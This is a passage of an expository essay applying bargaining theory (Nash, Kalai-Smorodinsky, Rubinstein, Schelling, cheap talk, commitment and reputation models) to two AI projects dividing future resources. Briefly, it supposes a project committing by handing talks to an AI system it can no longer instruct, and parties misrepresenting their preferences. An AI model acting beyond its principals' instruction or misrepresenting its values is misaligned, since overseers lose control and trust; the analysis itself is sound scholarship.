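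Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, reached the same result. He also objected that a common argument for expecting an equilibrium, that A can work out what B will do by imagining itself in B's position, assumes B has only one rational choice. If B has several reasonable choices, A may guess wrong, and its strategy will then be a best reply to its guess rather than to what B does. Pearce thought this especially important where there is no precedent, as in a nuclear war between superpowers. A division of the lightcone would have no precedent either. Bicchieri (1988), in *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*, likewise argued that a range of beliefs can be rational in a game with several equilibria, so rationality does not guarantee that the players will reach any equilibrium.

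A shared custom can lead both sides to the same equilibrium. Bernheim borrows Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two locals would probably both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. But if a local must meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice. Two AI projects with different histories, or two AI systems with different training, could be in the same position.

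Another possible answer is that A and B could learn what to expect from each other in smaller bargains before the one that counts. Bernheim replies that if the parties know they are in a series of bargains, the whole series is a single larger game, with its own uncertainty about strategies. Torges argues that the early rounds could even be worse, because a side that insists on 60 and suffers a breakdown may think the loss worthwhile if the other side learns to accept 40 in later rounds.

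None of this makes a clash likely. Rationalizable outcomes are those that reason alone cannot exclude, and they include both efficient equilibria as well as the clash. Bernheim says that what people expect of one another is a matter of psychology. Only evidence about how real parties behave can show how often they miscoordinate.

### Talking before the demands

A and B could discuss their plans before they name their demands. Economists use the term cheap talk for communication that does not directly affect payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for whether to believe a statement about what the speaker will do. A statement is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

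If two friends want to eat together and like three restaurants equally, "I'm going to the second one" passes both tests, so saying it settles where they eat. A promise to work hard in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both. The game theorist Robert Aumann described a case in between, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, which is worth 9 to each. A hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other is waiting for the stag, and 7 if both chase rabbits. "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing, but a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also like the other to believe it. Aumann concluded that the statement gives the other hunter no reason to believe it, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal. Lo (2007) observes in *Language and Coordination Games* that adding a round of talk to a coordination game does not by itself make coordination the only prediction.

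In a bargain, A's statement "I will demand 60" is self-committing, because if B believes it, B will demand 40 and A will then want to demand 60. But B can say the same just as credibly. If the parties share whatever neither claims, as in Chicken, the statement is not self-signalling, since a side that plans to demand 40 would also want its rival to expect 60.

In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk can help the firms coordinate partially, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly. He noted that his analysis also applies to bargaining between fully informed parties.

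A couple choosing between two evenings out shows how partial coordination works. Each gets 2 from going together to their own favourite, 1 from going together to the other's, and 0 if they go separately. In the mixed equilibrium without communication, each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time, so they end up apart 5 times in 9 and each expects only 2/3. Suppose they first announce plans simultaneously, follow them if they match, and otherwise play the mixed equilibrium. Each now has a reason to sometimes announce the other's favourite, because going there together gives them 1, which is better than the 2/3 they expect from the fallback. In the new mixed equilibrium, each announces their own favourite four times in five, and the chance that they end up apart falls from about 56% to about 38%.

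The same procedure does not help A and B in the 60/40 game. Their fallback is worth 40 to each, the same as giving way, so neither has a reason to announce 40. Announcing 60 has no downside and might work, so both do it. Neither gains an advantage, and the chance of breakdown is still 1/9, or 4/9 if breakdown is worth 30 to each. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite a related result by Rabin about bargaining that follows talk. If the parties know each other's strategies, apart from any random choices, each can expect at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which is 40 here. If their beliefs may be wrong, this guarantee no longer holds.

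Talk would help more if it ended in agreement. Bernheim thinks that two parties who had agreed on an equilibrium would very probably play it, even without a binding contract, because each would expect the other to. But he notes that the discussion leading to that agreement is presumably itself a game. Torges makes the same point about AI systems, arguing that any choice of equilibrium favours one side, so choosing one is another bargain.

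The two sides could settle on a division without talking if one moved first. If B sees that A has irrevocably demanded 60, B's best reply is to demand 40, so they avoid a breakdown. Both sides would then want to go first. Torges expects a close race between AI developers to be more like simultaneous play, because each would lock in its choice before seeing the other's. In his simple model, coordination is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and a developer that far ahead may not need a deal.

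## Rules for choosing a division, and why the parties may not share one

Since 1950, economists have tried to show that one division in the bargaining range is better justified than the rest. They call a rule that picks one division from any such range a bargaining solution. If A and B followed the same rule and agreed on the facts it depends on, their demands would always be compatible. But there are serious arguments for several rules, and these can pick very different divisions when one side is stronger than the other.

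### Four rules

The best-known rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Let *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> be the utility each side gets from a division, and *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> what each gets from breakdown. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two gains:

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

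In the example with 100 units, where each party's values are linear and each would get 30 units from a fight, an even split gives each party a gain of 20, so the product of the gains is 400. A 60–40 split gives gains of 30 and 10, so the product is 300.

Nash derived this formula from four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-efficient. If the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they must gain equally. The choice must not depend on the units of either side's utility, because utility numbers only represent how a party ranks outcomes and gambles, and multiplying them all by ten leaves that ranking unchanged. Finally, if some options are removed but the chosen one remains, it must still be chosen, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

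Only the product formula meets all four conditions. We can prove this by rescaling each side's utilities so that breakdown is worth 0 and the division with the largest product is worth 1. No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that outcome would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger symmetrical set, bounded by the line where the utilities add up to 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry pick out (1, 1). Removing the extra options leaves (1, 1) available, so the last condition means it is still chosen.

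Nash assumed that the bargainers were highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Two AI projects might not be equally skilled, particularly if one had a much better AI system negotiating for it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution by replacing the condition about irrelevant alternatives with one about improvements. Roughly, if B can now get at least as much as before at every level of utility for A, B should not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose each side can gain at most 100 above breakdown, and a compromise gives each a gain of 75. A new technology then adds an outcome that gives A a gain of 100 and B a gain of 70. B can still get at least as much as before whatever A gets, but the Nash solution moves to the new outcome and B's gain falls from 75 to 70.

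The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. If *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> are the most that each side could get from a deal the other would accept, it is the efficient division at which

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) / (*m*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) = (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) / (*m*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

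In the technology example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side a gain of about 77. But its result can also depend on limits that don't affect the Nash solution. Suppose that in the 100-unit example B has no use for more than 50 units. The Nash solution is still 50–50. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A could gain at most 40 and B at most 20, so A's gain must be twice B's, and the division becomes about 57–43. The cap leaves B with about seven fewer units, even though an even split would not exceed it.

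*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) discusses two more rules. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two sides' gains as large as possible, which usually means that both sides gain equally. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the two utilities. Both rules require a common unit for the two sides' utilities. The utilitarian rule also ignores what each side would get if bargaining failed, so it can pick a division that one side would rather fight than accept.

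When both sides have linear values and want the same resources, the first three rules give the same division even if the odds are uneven. If A has a 90% chance of winning and a fight would destroy 40 of the 100 units, A expects 54 units from fighting and B expects 6. All three rules split the 40 saved units equally, so A gets 74 and B gets 26. The utilitarian rule doesn't single out a division, because every full division adds up to 100. The first three rules give different divisions when extra resources are worth less to a party that already has many.

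### An uneven case

The rules can give very different divisions in Forethought's model, where the winner of the race gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and utility is logarithmic (base 10). At even odds, all four rules give an even split. If A instead has a 90% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to A and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to B, so A refuses any share below about 40%, while B would accept as little as three units.

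If A's share is *s*, its gain from a deal is 0.4 + log *s*, and B's gain is 3.6 + log(1 − *s*). The product of the gains is largest where

(1 − *s*)(3.6 + log(1 − *s*)) = *s*(0.4 + log *s*)

which puts *s* at about 0.885. For Kalai-Smorodinsky, A's greatest possible gain is 0.40 and B's is 3.38. Each side gets about 82% of its maximum when *s* is about 0.849. The unweighted sum of utilities is log *s* + log(1 − *s*) plus a constant, which is largest at one-half. A and B might also consider simply dividing the prize in proportion to the odds. None of these figures comes from Forethought; they are new arithmetic on its assumptions.

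| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian (equal gains in utility) | 99.94% | 0.06% |
| In proportion to the odds | 90% | 10% |
| Nash | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Utilitarian (unweighted sum) | 50% | 50% |

The egalitarian result follows from the logarithm, although it looks perverse. A already expects a utility of 3.6 and can never get more than 4, so it can gain at most 0.4. For B, the same gain means going from a utility of 0.4 to 0.8, or from 2.5 units to about 6.

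Suppose A demands 90%, because it would win nine races in ten, and B demands the 15.1% it would get under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The demands add up to 105.1%, so the bargain fails even though each side asked for what a defensible rule would give it. It would also fail if A alone switched to Nash's rule, since A would then demand 88.5% and the total would be 103.6%.

Neither side has much to gain from insisting. A would lose about 0.025 in utility by accepting 84.9% instead of 90%, but about 0.33 if bargaining broke down. Holding out would be worthwhile for A only if it were about 93% sure that B would give way, and for B only if it were about 94% sure that A would. Two parties who made this calculation would probably settle. But a government might regard its share as a matter of justice, and developers might build an AI system to apply one rule whatever the other side does.

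### Arguments from strategy

Any of these rules would have a stronger claim if parties who cared only about their own shares ended up following it. Nash tried to show this for his own rule in 1953. He altered the demand game so that demands totalling slightly more than 100 would probably succeed and larger totals would probably fail. He called this smoothing the game and studied what happens as the smoothing shrinks to nothing and the sharp cut-off returns.

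In the smoothed game, each side weighs a larger share against a greater risk of breakdown. Suppose each side gets 30 from breakdown and the current demands are 60 for A and 40 for B. One more unit would raise A's gain from 30 to 31, or about 3%, and B's from 10 to 11, or 10%. The added risk is the same for both, so B has more reason to raise its demand. The two sides' incentives balance only near the division that maximizes the product of their gains, which here is 50–50. The economist Rasmusen bases a bargaining model on much the same intuition, that the side with the bigger share loses more from breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

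*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) quotes the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who found Nash's smoothing argument ingenious and mathematically sound but could not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel also object that Nash's method assumes an excessive total reduces both sides' payoffs in the same proportion. If it reduces A's payoff faster than B's, A becomes more cautious and the method selects a division that is better for B. With the right degree of unevenness, it can select any efficient division in which both sides gain, so Nash's argument assumes even treatment of the two sides rather than proving it.

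A bargain over the lightcone would fit the smoothed game only if both sides were unsure which demands were compatible. Nobody knows exactly how much of the universe is reachable, so a demand for a fixed number of galaxies might not leave enough for the other side. But the parties could demand percentages instead, and 60% plus 50% is too much whatever the total. Even if some doubt remained, A and B would need similar estimates of the risk that their demands were incompatible, and two projects that built their AI systems separately might not have them.

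John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead compared equilibria by how much doubt about the other side's choice each could withstand. Suppose A and B are unsure whether they will settle on 50–50 or 60–40 in A's favour, and breakdown is worth 30 to each. A should demand 50 if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that B will do the same, and should demand 60 only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will accept 40. B should demand 50 if it sees at least an even chance that A will do the same, and should accept 40 if it sees at least an even chance that A will demand 60. The even split therefore holds up under a wider range of beliefs, so it "risk-dominates" the other, in Harsanyi and Selten's term.

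This comparison multiplies what A would lose by unilaterally leaving an equilibrium by what B would lose by doing the same. At 50–50, A would lose 20 by demanding 60 and B would lose 10 by demanding 40, for a product of 200. At 60–40, each would lose 10 by demanding 50, for a product of 100, so 50–50 wins. Between any two efficient divisions, the one with the larger Nash product wins. When the sides are evenly matched, the test gives no winner between 60–40 and 40–60, because their products are equal.

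Risk dominance suits a first encounter between rivals better than the other strategic arguments, since A and B might well be unsure which equilibrium the other expected. But it assumes that both sides resolve this uncertainty in the same way. If A uses risk dominance and B expects the stronger party to get its way, their demands may not match.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, has the parties take turns making offers. Suppose each refusal shrinks the value of the prize by 10%, and whoever is proposing can expect a share *x*. The other party could refuse and propose in the next round, which is worth 0.9*x* to it now, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.9*x*. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, and the first proposer gets about 52.6%. If each refusal shrinks the prize by only 1%, the first proposer gets about 50.3%. When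 rounds are very short, the prize shrinks very little between offers, so going first gives almost no advantage. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reviews bargaining theory and notes that if refusals instead carry a risk that talks collapse, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks.

This result depends on how much each side loses from delay. If the prize loses value three times as fast for B as for A, A gets about three-quarters of it when rounds are short. Rubinstein proved that the first proposer takes everything if each party instead loses a fixed amount every round and the first proposer loses even slightly less than the other.

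Two AI projects would keep competing while they talked. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* examines parties who play another game in every round they disagree. If they are patient enough, there can again be many equilibria, and in some of them fully informed, rational parties delay agreement and waste resources. One project might pull ahead during the talks, which would change the disagreement point. Rubinstein's model also leaves out the possibility that one side makes a demand it cannot withdraw.

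In the economist Peyton Young's 1993 model, pairs drawn from two populations bargain again and again, and no one has to reason about the whole game. Each bargainer looks at a sample of earlier demands, usually makes the demand that would have done best against them, and occasionally makes a mistake. Mistakes sometimes shift the populations from one customary division to another, and some are harder to dislodge than others. If mistakes are rare, then in the long run the populations spend nearly all their time close to the Nash solution.

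In a related game, both sides must name the same division or get nothing. Hwang, Lim and colleagues show in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* that the division that becomes customary in the long run depends on the kind of mistakes people make. If every mistake is equally likely, the result approximates the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If people depart from their best response only by asking for more, the result is the Nash solution. If they are also less likely to make departures that would lose them more, the result is the egalitarian solution. Hwang and colleagues think this last case best fits their experiments with people.

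A and B would divide the lightcone only once, so no custom could form around doing it. They might carry over a custom from smaller bargains, or AI systems might absorb one from human writing. But a custom that suits business deals may work poorly in a bargain where one side has a 90% chance of taking the universe.

### Normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for disagreement over which principle to use when choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They have in mind cases such as two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a rule. If one company optimises its system for the largest total gain and the other for equal gains, the systems can fail to reach any deal even though both were built to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues compare this to disputes about fairness that have held back international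 climate policy.

Their main example is an uneven version of the couple's choice between two evenings out, here concerts of Bach and Stravinsky. If they both hear Bach, the first person gets 4 and the second gets 1. If they both hear Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach has the larger total, 5 against 4, so the utilitarian rule favours it. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off person, so the egalitarian rule favours it. Tossing a coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. The product of these, 4.5, is the highest they can reach, so Nash's rule favours the coin. Each person can therefore propose a different plan and defend it on principle.

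The problem is easy to miss in symmetric games. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, whenever the players can reach a pair of payoffs, they can also reach that pair with the roles reversed. If one concert gives payoffs of 3 and 2, and the other gives 2 and 3, a fair coin gives both people the same expected payoff and the largest possible total, so it satisfies any rule that treats them alike. The bargain between A and B at even odds is similar because an even split is the obvious choice. Researchers who study only evenly matched parties could easily conclude that a shared commitment to fairness would solve the problem.

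Real AI projects would hardly ever be symmetric. They would differ in computing power, population, wealth, willingness to take risks and the chance of winning a fight, and each difference gives someone an argument for a different share. Committing to some impartial rule does exclude a few outcomes. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, one equilibrium gives payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gives 1 and 11, and no impartial rule would favour the second. But most of the dispute remains, because in the uneven case above the five rules give A anywhere from 50% to 99.94%, while the whole bargaining range runs from about 40% to nearly 100%.

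Parties also tend to prefer whichever principle gives them more, as Nalebuff (2019) warns. He describes a negotiation over $5 million that his company and a partner 2,000 times its size could save by buying ingredients together. An even split would have given his company $2.5 million, while a split in proportion to size would have given it about $2,500. He adds that even two sides who accept the same axioms can reach different answers if they frame the problem differently.

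Nalebuff mentions a procedure by the game theorist Eric van Damme that settles such disputes and leads to the Nash solution. Each side names a bargaining solution. If the two results clash, the parties rule out any outcome that would give a side more than its own solution gave it, then apply both solutions to what remains. Suppose A uses Nash's rule in the uneven case and B uses Kalai-Smorodinsky. At first, A claims 88.5% and B claims 15.1%. After one round of cuts, B's claim falls to about 13.1%, but A's stays the same, because removing options that Nash's rule would not select doesn't change its result. B keeps conceding until it accepts the division A proposed, so it would have done no worse by naming Nash's rule at the start. But B can foresee this, and a side that expects to lose under the procedure has a reason to reject it.

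### Comparing utilities across opposed values

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules raise a further dispute because they require deciding how much of one side's satisfaction equals a given amount of the other's. Nash's rule doesn't require this comparison. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack swap possessions, and the swap his rule selects is worth 12 to Bill on Bill's scale and 5 to Jack on Jack's. This doesn't mean that Bill gained more, because the two scales have no common unit.

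When A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks, there may be no neutral way to compare how much A values a paperclip with how much B values a thumbtack. They could compare the resources each side gets instead, but a galaxy could matter far more to one side than to the other. The utilitarian rule also requires A to count B's satisfaction as a benefit, when A may regard everything B makes as worthless or worse.

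In the logarithmic example, if A's utility has weight *w* and B's has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sum is largest when A's share is *w*. Equal weights give a 50–50 split and weights proportional to the odds give 90–10, so agreeing on the weights is as hard as agreeing on the shares.

One proposal is to rescale each party's utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, then maximise the sum. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. In his example, the sum is largest at an outcome worth −1 to a party that would have had 0 without a compromise. He also shows that parties who maximise different weighted sums will often miss an efficient outcome, even when each sum takes everyone's interests into account. They need the same weights, and he thinks they should get them by first choosing a point on the efficient frontier.

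Nash's rule avoids the exchange rate, but it favours parties that don't mind risk. Suppose the odds are even, fighting destroys nothing, A's values are linear and B's are logarithmic. A then insists on at least half, while B would accept 1%. The Nash solution gives A about 86% and B about 14%, even though they are equally strong. If B's values were linear too, the only acceptable deal would be an even split. B therefore has a reason to pretend that its values are linear, so the result depends on Nash's assumption that each side knows the other's preferences. Stastny and colleagues point out that parties may not disclose their preferences honestly.

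### Focal points

Parties might coordinate on a division without proving that it is the right one. Schelling observed that people who need to match each other's choices often pick an option because it stands out and each expects the other to notice it too. Economists call such an option a focal point, or Schelling point. Two countries might set their border at a river, for example, even though a line a few miles away would be just as fair. A focal point can also help parties with conflicting interests coordinate, as long as they expect the same one.

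Treutlein argues that the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, could serve as a focal point. He is writing about evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that agents too far apart ever to affect each other could still benefit by giving weight to each other's values, because each agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do. These agents cannot negotiate, so each has to guess which compromise the others will pick. Treutlein expects them to favour a simple one based on plausible axioms. The Nash solution meets both criteria, and several strategic models lead to it. He also found more than ten times as many academic papers when he searched for the Nash solution and noncooperative bargaining as when he ran similar searches for Kalai-Smorodinsky.

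Treutlein is cautious about this argument. It rests on a judgement of what is psychologically plausible, and he admits that the number of papers may reflect Nash's fame and his solution having come first. In one respect the argument works better for two AI projects on Earth than for agents elsewhere in the universe, who would not have heard of Nash. Both projects would know of him, and their AI systems would probably have learned from the same literature. But the projects would also know their own positions. B could see that it would get 15.1% under Kalai-Smorodinsky instead of 11.5%, and it could find respectable papers in favour of that solution too.

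One of Treutlein's objections to Kalai-Smorodinsky also raises a difficulty for Nash's rule. When three parties divide a surplus and two of them have identical values, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives half to the shared values and half to the third party's, while Nash's rule gives two-thirds to the shared values. Treutlein thinks Nash's result is fairer because two parties hold those values. But if A could count nine copies of its AI system as separate parties, Nash's rule would give A's values 90% of the surplus. A and B would therefore have to agree on who counts as a party before applying the rule.

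They would also have to agree on the disagreement point. If A puts its chance of winning at 90% and B puts A's chance at only 80%, Nash's rule gives A 88.5% by A's estimate and 78.5% by B's. A therefore demands 88.5% and B demands 21.5%, which adds up to 110%, even though both followed the same rule correctly. Treutlein notes that parties may also choose what they would do after a breakdown to improve their bargaining position, and that the Nash solution based on such threats can leave a party worse off than in an ordinary equilibrium without a deal.

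Simpler divisions may stand out more. An even split requires no estimate of the odds and no theory of utility, and a split in proportion to the odds requires only the estimate. When A and B are evenly matched, both rules give 50–50. When A has a 90% chance of winning, the even split gives A 50% and the proportional split gives it 90%, and each side can sincerely believe that its own choice is the obvious one.

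## How commitment to a demand leads to breakdown

When no rule settles the division, one side can try to settle it by making itself unable to accept less. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why this can work. Whatever division two sides are about to agree on, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. If one side visibly gives up its freedom to retreat, its rival can only concede or fight.

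Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's final offer. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would walk away, and the seller can see this. Schelling also noticed that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the bet only moves the negotiation to someone who may be harder to reach.

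Union leaders can commit themselves to a demand by persuading their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. Governments can do so by stirring up public opinion against concessions. A negotiator can also carry instructions that nobody can change in time. An AI project might commit itself by handing the talks to an AI system that it can no longer instruct. Each of these tactics works only if the other side knows about it.

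In the running example, where a fight leaves each side with 30 of the 100 units on average, A could bind itself to demanding 69. B would get 31 by conceding and 30 by fighting, so it would concede. If A bound itself to demanding 75, B would get only 25 by conceding, so it would fight. A side that overestimates how much its rival will concede can therefore cause a breakdown on its own.

The party that can commit has the advantage, even if it is the weaker one. Schelling imagines a society in which some people treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When a believer bargains with a non-believer, only the believer can make a final offer. An AI system that could prove it would keep to a demand might have the same advantage over a better-armed government that could always change its mind.

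### When both sides bind themselves

If two believers bargain in person, the first to make a firm offer wins. Schelling then supposes that they bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives, and may already have signed his own. If the two demands are incompatible, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

Schelling expected fear of this outcome to discourage commitments. Later economists built models to find out when that fear is enough. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes one that Vincent Crawford published in 1982. Two sides decide at the same time what to demand and whether to attempt commitment, knowing only how likely they are to lose different amounts by backing down. If their demands clash, each learns its own loss from backing down but not the other's, then either sticks to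 its demand or concedes.

Crawford found that breakdown is hardest to avoid when commitments will probably fail. Dutta's simplified version shows why. In it, a side that backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of facing the larger loss, both are about to demand 50 of 100 units, and A considers demanding 52. The bargain breaks down only if both sides face the larger loss, which happens one time in a hundred, so A loses half a unit on average. A gains two units if it alone faces the larger loss, and one if neither side does and they split the difference. These gains average about one unit, so A does better on average by demanding 52.

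B can reason in the same way. As long as the chance of the high cost is below 50%, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. If that chance is 40%, there is an equilibrium in which both sides demand 70% of the prize and the bargain breaks down 16% of the time. When the high cost is more likely, an even split can also be an equilibrium, because a side that demands more too often meets a rival that cannot back down. But even if the chance is 90%, there is still an equilibrium in which both sides demand 95% and the bargain breaks down 81% of the time.

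*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) assumes that each side can irrevocably commit to a demand at a small cost. The model has two equilibria in which one side takes the whole surplus, and a symmetric one in which the sides probably fail to agree.

A simple example shows why breakdown is so likely. Suppose the prize is worth 100, breakdown is worth nothing, and two unbound sides split the prize evenly. Binding oneself to demand the whole prize lowers a side's payoff by 1. If B binds itself with probability *r*, A expects 100(1 − *r*) − 1 from binding itself and 50(1 − *r*) from waiting, which are equal when *r* = 0.98. If each side binds itself 98% of the time, both do so, and bargaining breaks down, about 96% of the time. A smaller reduction in payoff makes breakdown even more likely, because a side that waits against a bound rival gets nothing anyway, so it risks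 only that reduction by binding itself.

In a 2008 article, the same two economists added the possibility that an attempt to commit fails. This removes the equilibria in which one side gives way in advance. If A's attempt might fail, B has a reason to make one too, since B may end up the only side bound. Dutta reports that both sides then demand as much as they can. If each attempt holds with probability *q*, independently of the other, both hold and the talks break down with probability *q*². Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, list the conditions behind this result: the parties give up little by attempting a commitment, the attempt may fail, a commitment that holds can't be reversed, and the parties can make attempts only before the talks.

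### Trying to take 90%

The same trap appears in a small game. A and B each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to try to bind themselves to demanding 90% of a prize. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. If neither side is bound, they split the prize evenly. If only one is bound, the other concedes and takes 10%. If both are bound, both get nothing.

If only A tries, it gets 90% half the time and 50% otherwise, an average of 70%. B averages 30%. If both try, A is equally likely to get 90%, 50%, 10% or nothing, an average of 37.5%. The table gives A's average share first.

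| | B doesn't try | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | 50%, 50% | 30%, 70% |
| **A tries** | 70%, 30% | 37.5%, 37.5% |

Each side does better by trying to commit to its demand, whatever the other side does. Trying raises its expected share from 50% to 70% if the other side doesn't try, and from 30% to 37.5% if the other side does. Both sides therefore try, and the bargain breaks down a quarter of the time. Each side expects 37.5%, instead of the 50% it would get if neither tried.

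In the 60/40 game, each side's best demand depended on the other's. Here, each side's choice of whether to bind itself is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Binding itself is the better choice whatever the other does, so predicting the rival correctly doesn't help. Both sides would gain from an enforceable agreement not to bind themselves, but each would have to be sure that the other had not already secretly bound itself.

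If attempts to commit to a demand succeed more than 80% of the time, a side does better not to try when its rival does, and the game becomes more like Chicken. Just below that level, both sides still try, and bargaining breaks down nearly 64% of the time.

A smaller demand is less tempting. If each side could try to commit only to demanding 60%, a side whose rival tried would average 37.5% by trying too and 45% by holding back, since conceding would still leave it 40%. But if it could choose any demand, it would average 47.5% by trying for the whole prize. A custom of making only moderate commitments would therefore be hard to sustain.

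The example assumes that a rival would rather take 10% than fight. If breakdown is worth 30 units to each side, as in the running example, a demand for 90 would only start a fight. Each side could still try for 69, and both would, so each would expect 45 units instead of 50. The chance of breakdown would still be a quarter, but the loss would be smaller because breakdown would be less bad for both sides.

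Dutta has a more basic objection to models that fix the odds of success in advance. He finds it unclear why a commitment device should force someone to back down regardless of what the other side does. If A sees B give way, A has good reason to stand firm. Yet the 90% example assumes that the two sides split the prize when both their attempts to commit fail.

How much a side demands may also affect whether its rival concedes. Suppose A demands 80 out of 100 and B demands 60. A would get 40 by conceding, but B would get only 20, so B has more reason to stand firm. In a version of Dutta's model that includes this effect, breakdown never happens in equilibrium if both sides face the same cost of retreat and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Breakdown also disappears when the two costs are independent, provided high costs are likely enough. These results are encouraging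 for parties that know both sides' costs, but two secretive AI projects might not know them.

People in one laboratory experiment demanded less than these models predict. In Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, participants divided €12 and could make commitments that were certain to hold. Most committed to demanding about half, and in later rounds almost every pair reached a deal. These participants had an obvious even split available, but two projects with unequal chances of winning a fight may not.

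### How long a commitment lasts

Commitments do less harm if they expire. In Miettinen and Perea's model, both sides can commit to a demand before each round of talks, but every commitment lapses when the round ends. The side that will make the offer has no reason to commit, because it can wait to see what the other has demanded. The responder commits to the most that the proposer would give up rather than wait another round, and they agree at once. If each round of delay shrinks the prize by 10%, talks can go on for many rounds, and commitments cost almost nothing, the responder gets about 52.6%, which is the proposer's share in Rubinstein's model without commitments.

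If commitments lapse at random times, the two sides reach a deal after a delay. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), they start with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. An AI project that wanted to bargain firmly without risking a permanent breakdown could therefore give its commitments an expiry date, although this would also encourage its rival to wait.

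Familiarity can also help. In Dutta, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, familiar bargainers agree immediately even though conceding carries a penalty. The model represents familiarity by ruling out plans that both bargainers would rather abandon together for something better. That seems a lot to expect of rivals negotiating this kind of settlement for the first time.

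Having more than two parties adds another difficulty if each can block a deal. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines talks in which players can declare, before each vote, that they will reject any share below some threshold, and each declaration binds with a given probability. If a deal requires unanimity, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only when there are few players and declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, because the others can leave out a stubborn player. But several AI projects could not safely outvote one that could ruin the resources they were dividing.

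### Reputation and the long future

A party can also hold firm without binding itself, if its rival thinks it might be incapable of compromise. Abreu and Gul published a well-known model of this in 2000. In such models, as Chlaß and Miettinen summarise them, even a small chance that some bargainers are stubborn lets the others build commitment power. A flexible party can imitate a stubborn one and wait for its rival to give in.

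Suppose A and B each demand 60 units, and either can concede at any time and take 40. Each year of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5%. A side that waits another year loses 5% of 40, or two units, but gains 20 if its rival concedes. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the rival has at least about a 10% chance of conceding that year. In equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate of about 10% a year.

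The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems that it will never concede. If each side had a 1% chance of being truly stubborn at the start, every flexible party would have conceded within about 46 years. Two stubborn parties would never settle, but they would meet in only one of every 10,000 bargains, so most of the loss comes from delay. A flexible party can expect the equivalent of only 40 units today, so two flexible parties together lose about a fifth of the prize.

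More patience does not reduce this loss. If the parties lost a tenth as much from each year of delay, they would be willing to hold out ten times as long. By this logic, a standoff over the lightcone could last a very long time, since the reachable region shrinks slowly. In practice, the balance of power would probably shift before the standoff ended. One side might gain a decisive lead, or the other might attack to prevent it.

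This kind of reputation matters even in a single bargain, so it could affect a permanent division. An AI system that rigidly applied one rule of division would be truly stubborn, and its rival would have to guess whether it faced such a system or one that was only pretending to be stubborn.

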